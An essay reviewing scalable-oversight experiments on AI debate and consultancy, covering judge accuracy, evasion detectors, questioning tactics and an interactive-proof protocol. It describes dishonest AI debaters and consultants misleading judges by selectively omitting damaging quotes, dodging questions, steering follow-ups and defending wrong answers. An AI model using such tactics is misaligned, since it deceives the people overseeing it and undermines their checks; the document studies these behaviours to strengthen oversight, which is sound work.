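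Other experiments allow questions in consultancy but not in debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave each side three short speeches in its debates and had the judge question a single expert in its consultancy. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

These results don't establish that an opponent improves judges' accuracy more than the right to ask questions does, because the two groups started at different levels and the debate group had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies, and at those sample sizes the difference in final accuracy isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.25). The experiment also changed two things at once, so it can't show what questions would add to a debate.

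One of its rules suggests that newer models evade in their own way. Each debater's argument had to fit a broader position. For example, a debater who said that a 1970s policy on supersonic aircraft only concerned research had to argue consistently with the false view that such aircraft never existed. The researchers wanted to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording. They also expected that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words, so that the debater with the wrong answer never quite defended it. They give this as a reason for the rule, but don't say how often it would have happened.

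Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, remove one motive for evasion by letting models change their answers. Two models with different answers to an exam question look for the exact point on which they disagree, and after each turn either may adopt the other's answer. Judges who read the result were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a standard debate in which neither side could switch.

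An expert who can concede doesn't need to avoid a question with an embarrassing answer. But the method assumes that both models are generally reliable and are trying to find the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues say that it is as vulnerable as debate to a fundamentally dishonest model. Such a model could keep its answer, or persuade the other model to give up a correct one, and the judge would then see two experts agreeing on something false.

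### Do model judges check what debaters tell them?

A language model judge has some advantages in catching evasions, since it can reread the whole transcript without getting bored or annoyed by emojis. But it still has to compare the reply with the question, and some model judges seem not to check much of what they read.

Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution and another, the critic, say whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with having the proposer argue alone, and scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

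| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

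In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. Neither was true in the last two pairs. Those judges checked the solution tens of percentage points less often when the transcript included a critic. They took the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarized it.

A judge that summarizes testimony will have trouble noticing an evasion. If a debater says "As I've already shown, the stowaway wrecked the engine", such a judge may record that the debater has shown it. This is an inference from how the judges treated critics, since the experiment didn't test evasive replies. With only five pairs of models, it's also hard to separate the habit of checking from general ability.

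Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' performance, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The proposers' replies to criticism, whether good or evasive, hardly affected the verdicts. In the story debates, by contrast, many of the decisive quotations came only after a challenge.

Debates don't always help stronger judges either. In the experiment with human judges described above, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The debaters must have persuaded Claude Sonnet 4 out of some correct answers, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether evasion played any part.

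A model that grades arguments for quality may rate insincere ones higher. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first established four models' positions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked each question five times and then in different words, and kept only the 145 of 300 questions on which every model was consistent under rewording. The models then debated these questions, sometimes defending their own position and sometimes the opposite one.

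Debaters won more often when they defended their own position. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared two arguments by the same debater, it tended to give higher ratings to the one against the debater's own position, particularly for clarity and relevance. Relevance is close to what an evasion detector measures, and an argument can be clear and relevant even if its author would say the opposite when asked directly.

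These results also complicate how other experiments label debaters as honest or dishonest. A model defending a wrong answer may believe that answer, in which case it has no more reason to evade questions than an honest debater. Carro and colleagues point out that experiments with a fixed correct answer treat defending a falsehood as lying, regardless of what the debater believes.

### Labelling an evasion and inferring dishonesty

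Software that labels evasive replies could help a judge who reads too quickly. Systems entered in the contest on interviews with US presidents must produce this kind of label. But a label shows only that a reply didn't give the information requested. To decide whether the debater is dishonest, the judge also needs to know how often honest debaters get the same label.

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that dishonest debaters evade 60% of questions and honest ones 30%. A flag from a perfect evasion detector would then raise the probability that a debater is dishonest from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the detector catches 80% of evasions and wrongly flags 20% of other replies. It flags 56% of dishonest debaters' replies and 38% of honest debaters' replies, so a flag raises the probability of dishonesty only to 60%, even though the detector labels 80% of replies correctly.

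Hedges can do more damage than random errors if a detector counts them as evasions, as the contest entry with the "It depends on..." rule does. Suppose honest debaters hedge in 30% of their replies and dishonest ones in 10%. All the rates in this example are invented. The table shows how strongly a flag from such a detector would indicate dishonesty.

| Detector | Honest replies flagged | Dishonest replies flagged | Chance of dishonesty after a flag |
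| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect, with hedges kept separate | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% accurate, with hedges kept separate | 38% | 56% | 60% |
| Otherwise perfect, but counts hedges as evasions | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| 80% accurate, and counts hedges as evasions | 56% | 62% | 53% |

At these rates, only a quarter of hedged replies come from dishonest debaters, so a hedge would be a sign of honesty if it were counted separately. Grouping hedges with evasions loses this information and makes the flag nearly worthless. However, the detector would have to tell real doubt from invented doubt, which requires checking the story. Trained annotators also often disagreed about vague replies, so a model trained on their labels learns from unreliable examples.

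GPT-4's sessions show other ways a correct label can mislead. In "The Cool War", a good detector would have flagged both debaters in almost every round, and the judge would still have been at 50%. In "Lex", it would have flagged only the dishonest debater, which would have been useful because the other debater had answered.

In "The Spy in the Elevator", a detector that compared each reply with the judge's latest question would have accepted several replies that were part of the evasion. For example, when the judge asked whether the war had caused the radiation, the consultant said yes and gave a quote. To catch the evasion, the detector would have had to compare the whole case with the original question about why the man never leaves.

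The evasion label would also miss false denials. If developers trained debaters only to avoid that label, a debater with a damaging fact to hide could learn to deny it instead, and a consultancy judge would see a clear answer with no flag.

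## Which ways of questioning get an answer?

A judge who recognizes an evasion still doesn't have the missing information, and repeating the question often gets the same reply. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, however, one judge got a dishonest consultant to reveal a damaging line by asking for exact passages from the story instead of asking about its contents.

### How a judge recovered seven missing words

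In "Muck Man", a convict named Asa becomes a changeling, a person whose body doctors have altered to suit another planet. The question was what the primary benefit of becoming a changeling seems to be. The correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue that it was superhuman powers. The judge initially gave the wrong answer a 45% chance of being right.

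| Round | What the judge had asked for | What the consultant supplied | Credence in the wrong answer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An opening statement | Asa's plans for revenge, and a fragment about the "advantages of changeling bodies" | 60% |
| 2 | More about that fragment, and the case for the other answer | A concession that shorter sentences were a "secondary benefit", with no quote about them | 50% |
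| 3 | The text around two quotes, and examples of powers | Words from before one quote, a description of what followed the other, and three examples | 70% |
| 4 | Whatever came just before one of the examples | Asa asking a doctor which changelings he has "orders for" | 55% |
| 5 | Answers to four questions, including whether people want to become changelings | "It's always voluntary" | 75% |
| 6 | Who goes to these planets, and most of the gap between two quotes | The law that lets convicts shorten their sentences | 65% |
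| 7 | Four exact stretches of text, in order of priority | The top-priority stretch with seven words missing | 40% |
| 8 | That stretch "COMPLETELY" | The missing words | 10% |
| 9 | A response to the judge's own reading of the story | An argument that shorter sentences were still secondary | 10% |

The consultant's evasions in the early rounds were hard to see. In round 3, the judge asked for the text around "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The consultant quoted the beginning of that sentence but nothing after it. The judge also asked what followed another quote, about barely habitable worlds. The consultant described the passage as a transition that said nothing about what changelings could do. When the judge saw the passage four rounds later, it said that even on Mars a man with redesigned lungs "could work more efficiently", which is half of the correct answer.

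The judge had told the consultant to answer every question, and numbered the questions in rounds 4 and 5. The consultant numbered its replies but still dodged a question. When the judge asked whether people who become changelings usually want to, the consultant replied that it was always voluntary and quoted a law on informed consent. That only told the judge that nobody is forced. The consultant didn't quote the line in the story that answers the question, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and the judge then moved to 75% for the wrong answer, the highest point of the session.

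The judge then asked the consultant to fill in most of a gap between two earlier quotes. The consultant filled the later part with the sentencing law and left out about twenty words at the start. In the next message, the judge asked for those words by their position numbers, 844 to 866. The consultant quoted up to word 852, then skipped to word 860.

The quote limit can't explain this omission, because the consultant used only about 320 of the 500 characters available and the missing words needed 43. The consultant came close to the missing line by saying, in their own words, that not many people had wanted to become labourers. But in the story, hardly anyone wanted to become a *changeling*, which counts directly against the answer the consultant was defending.

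After getting the full line, the judge was 90% confident in the correct answer. They still spent one more round explaining their reading of the story and asking what they had missed. The consultant mostly repeated earlier arguments but also quoted a new line about a convict who had wanted to return to the planet. The judge said there was nothing really new and voted.

Eight extra rounds lowered the judge's score by 0.40 points, to about −0.55, which is still better than the average for human debate or human consultancy. But Michael and colleagues picked this transcript because the questioning worked, and they call the outcome atypical. The judge was also lucky that the consultant had quoted text shortly before and shortly after the damaging line. If the nearest quotes had been a thousand words apart, the judge would have had far more text to ask for.

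### Requests the judge can check

A judge who hasn't read the story can't easily tell whether "It's always voluntary" answers the question. But if the judge asks for the text at positions 844 to 866, only one reply is correct, and the judge can tell from the position numbers whether any of it is missing. The consultant also can't claim the request is unclear.

The judge in the Pashkov consultancy missed a similar opportunity. The consultant's quote about the Cubans' arrest broke off, and asking for the next fifty words would have exposed the framing. The judge asked for a summary instead, which let the consultant choose what to include.

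Participants in the feedback sessions recommended several techniques, including asking for the words around a quote. They also suggested asking for evidence *against* the other answer, rather than for it, because they thought this made it harder for a consultant to say that the story contains none. A dishonest consultant then has to argue against the correct answer, and may have to say something false or quote a passage that weakens their case.

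But an honest consultant may also struggle to disprove an answer that the story never mentions. In the invented story about the freighter, the only evidence against a stowaway may be that none appears. The judge shouldn't treat a weak disproof as a sign of dishonesty in that case.

Participants also advised judges to build the best story they could for the opposing answer and confront the consultant with it. They said this made honest and dishonest consultants alike try harder to find evidence against the story. The judge therefore can't use the extra effort to tell whether a consultant is honest, but it may produce new quotes. Confronting the consultant with a specific story also makes it easier to notice when a reply avoids it. The "Muck Man" judge did this only in the last round, when the question was nearly settled, and it might have been more useful at 75% confidence.

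The notes recommend requiring AI debaters to use a set format, such as a bulleted list or a reply containing only quotes. This should put more information in each reply and leave less room for vagueness. Numbering the questions also helps, because a missing answer leaves a visible blank. It also keeps each question next to its reply, much as Rogers and Norton did by leaving the question on screen. But a consultant can fill every blank and still not answer, as the round 5 dodge shows.

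Participants recommended these techniques, but the experiment didn't compare sessions with and without them. The notes also include less promising advice, such as asking for the beginning and end of the story, which didn't help the Pashkov judge.

### How much can a random passage reveal?

The participants also suggested asking for randomly chosen passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't covered, then asking the consultant to explain them. A consultant can't prepare for every passage, and an unexpected one may not fit the account they have given.

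A random passage will rarely contain the decisive line, because a consultant can certify only about 1.8% of an average story per round. If only one line would settle the question and the judge considers both answers equally likely, a random request will remove at most about 0.02 bits of uncertainty on average. That is well below the 0.05-point penalty for each round.

A random request could be worth making only if the story had about three such lines, far enough apart to fall in different passages. The evidence that Pashkov framed the Cubans does appear in roughly three places, but one of them is the moment when he pockets the invoice, which meant nothing to the judge who saw it.

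Judges should usually do better by asking for the text next to a quote the consultant has already used than by asking for random passages. Dishonest consultants have to take their evidence from scenes that bear on the question, and those scenes often contain evidence for the other side too. In both "Muck Man" and the Pashkov consultancy, the consultant stopped quoting within fifty words of a damaging line, though with only two sessions that could be a coincidence. Random requests are still useful against a consultant who expects to be asked for nearby text and quotes only from harmless scenes.

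### Two methods from investigative interviews

Police interviewers also question people who know more than they do and may want to hide it. One method is to ask questions a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. Someone with a false alibi may have rehearsed what they ate at a restaurant, but not where the door was in relation to their table. A person who was there can try to remember, while a liar has to invent something. Interviewers can also question two suspects separately and compare their answers.

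This method depends on the suspect having to answer from memory. A debater has the story open and can take hours to reply, so surprise questions are less effective. A question about a randomly chosen passage can still be hard to answer, because the debater has to reconcile the passage with everything they have already said.

The other method is the strategic use of evidence. An interviewer who knows that a suspect's fingerprints were on a briefcase withholds this at first and asks the suspect to describe their movements, then asks whether they touched the briefcase. An innocent suspect has no reason to hide having touched it, but a guilty suspect who doesn't know about the fingerprints may deny it, and the interviewer can then show that the denial was false.

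The opposing debater, unlike the judge, has hidden evidence. In the freighter debate, the honest debater could ask, "Did anyone warn the captain about the leak before the launch?" before quoting the scene at supper. If the dishonest debater says no, the quote disproves their answer. If they say yes, they have conceded the main point. If they evade, they have failed to answer a simple yes-or-no question about the story.

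The simultaneous opening statements in the story debates already worked a little like this. In the asteroid debate, for example, the dishonest debater's opening denied something that the opponent's opening disproved. After the openings, debaters can adjust their account to fit whatever their opponent has quoted.

Holding evidence back is also risky, because the judge goes without the best evidence for a round and may vote before a second round, as the judge of "The Avenger" did. An honest debater should probably hold back a quote only when they have another strong one to open with.

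### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes and Christiano's form of cross-examination deals with debaters who stay vague so that they can choose a meaning after seeing where the attack comes from. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which hasn't seen the later arguments, and show the judge its answer. In their example about prime numbers, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy says "greater than 5 and at most 10", only 7 counts, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two. If it includes 5, the honest debater attacks the larger argument for counting 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the inconsistency. If the copies refuse to commit to a meaning, the honest debater can quote the refusal whenever the opponent tries to rely on the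 claim.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it doesn't take up the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it. It should also make strategic use of evidence easier. The honest debater could show the judge the supper scene immediately, then ask a copy from before that speech whether anyone had warned the captain. The copy wouldn't know about the quote, so the honest debater wouldn't have to hold it back.

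Developers can copy an AI debater, but experiments with human debaters need a substitute for copying. One version of the proposal uses teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room before the debate begins. If a debater seems to be changing a definition to suit the moment, the absent teammate returns and answers the same question from the notes written up to that point. The opposing team wins if its own absent member can tell which answer came from which person. The researchers hadn't tested this version. A losing team could use it as a gamble, since a blind guess would be right half the time.

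Cross-examination also needs a questioner who knows where the argument is weak. In consultancy, a judge could question several copies of the consultant and compare their answers, but copies with the same incentive to hide a line could all deny that it exists.

### A fixed penalty for unanswered questions

The rules could also deduct points from a debater for each unanswered question. The story experiment had no such deduction, so an evasion hurt the debater only if it lowered the judge's credence.

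The penalty would have to be large. In the earlier example of stalling, a dishonest debater scored −3.32 by answering truthfully and −1 if the judge gave up, so only a penalty of more than 2.32 points would make answering the better choice. A deduction of 0.05, like the one judges lose for a round, would make almost no difference. A large penalty also makes a false answer more attractive, particularly in consultancy.

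A large penalty can also badly hurt an honest debater's score. If the judge asks something the story doesn't answer, the accurate reply is to say so. If the rules count that reply as a failure to answer, a debater who finishes with the judge at 90% scores −2.47 instead of −0.15. Finishing at 18% with no penalty gives the same score, so the debater would be tempted to invent an answer.

The rules could penalize a debater who replies "the story doesn't say" only if the opponent quotes a passage that answers the question. This would be better than always exempting that reply, because dishonest debaters would then give it every time. Debaters could safely give the reply when it was true, but would risk exposure if they lied. The rule would still punish honest debaters who overlooked the passage, and it wouldn't work in consultancy, where only the consultant has read the story.

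A penalty also gives the opponent a reason to ask trap questions. "How many guards stood outside the villa?" takes 40 characters, so a debater could fit fifteen such questions into a 750-character speech. The other debater would then have 50 characters for each answer and no room for an argument. Loaded questions can also be traps. If the honest debater asks why the stowaway "never touched the engine", the dishonest debater can't answer as asked without giving up their case.

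The obvious protection is to let only the judge decide which questions carry a penalty, and to allow only one such question per round. Neither debater could then win just by asking more questions than the other could answer. But the judge would have to choose a question that the story probably answers, and might choose badly.

### When the answers steer the questions

A judge may unintentionally let the consultant choose the next question. The Pashkov judge spent the final round checking that this was the real Pashkov and not his double, a worry that came from the consultant's own plot summaries. This had nothing to do with the Cubans, so the consultant could respond at length without risk.

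In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how a person can follow up on answers without losing all protection against being misled. They consider someone questioning a single language model about a claim, much as a judge questions a consultant. In their main example, the model claims that a conference schedule it drew up has no conflicts.

Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, each round has at least a 1/J chance of finding a failure, whatever the model says.

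That guarantee doesn't cover questions prompted by the model's answers, because the model could steer the organizer towards parts of the schedule without conflicts. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed chance in every round for a random check. Let λ be that chance, and let ρ be the minimum probability that a random check exposes a false claim. The probability that a false claim survives the round is then at most

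1 − λρ

The other questions can follow the conversation freely, since the calculation assumes that they catch nothing.

This freedom makes the review longer. Suppose there are ten requirements and the organizer never makes a mistake. If every check is random, 29 passed checks bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. If only half are random, the review needs 59. Longer lists require more checks. With 100 requirements and an organizer who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a fully random review needs more than 300 passed checks.

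The protocol is also strict about non-answers: the organizer rejects the claim as soon as the model fails to supply the right records. Honest ignorance and trick questions matter less, because the organizer writes the list in advance and the records contain every answer. But an honest model can still fail a check. If it answers adequately 99% of the time, a true claim has at least about a 75% chance of passing every check over 29 rounds, and 55% over 59.

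A story judge can't write such a list, because there is no complete set of facts that must hold for an interpretation to be right. The judge could still decide in advance to spend, say, every third round on a passage chosen without regard to the consultant's last reply. This would limit the consultant's influence over the questions but wouldn't provide the same guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the protocol on people, but they ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. The questioner chose its own challenges instead of drawing random checks. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions under questioning from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%,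 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Haiku did much worse on questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, although Sonnet had no instructions to deceive it. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims, and so challenged only those it partly understood.
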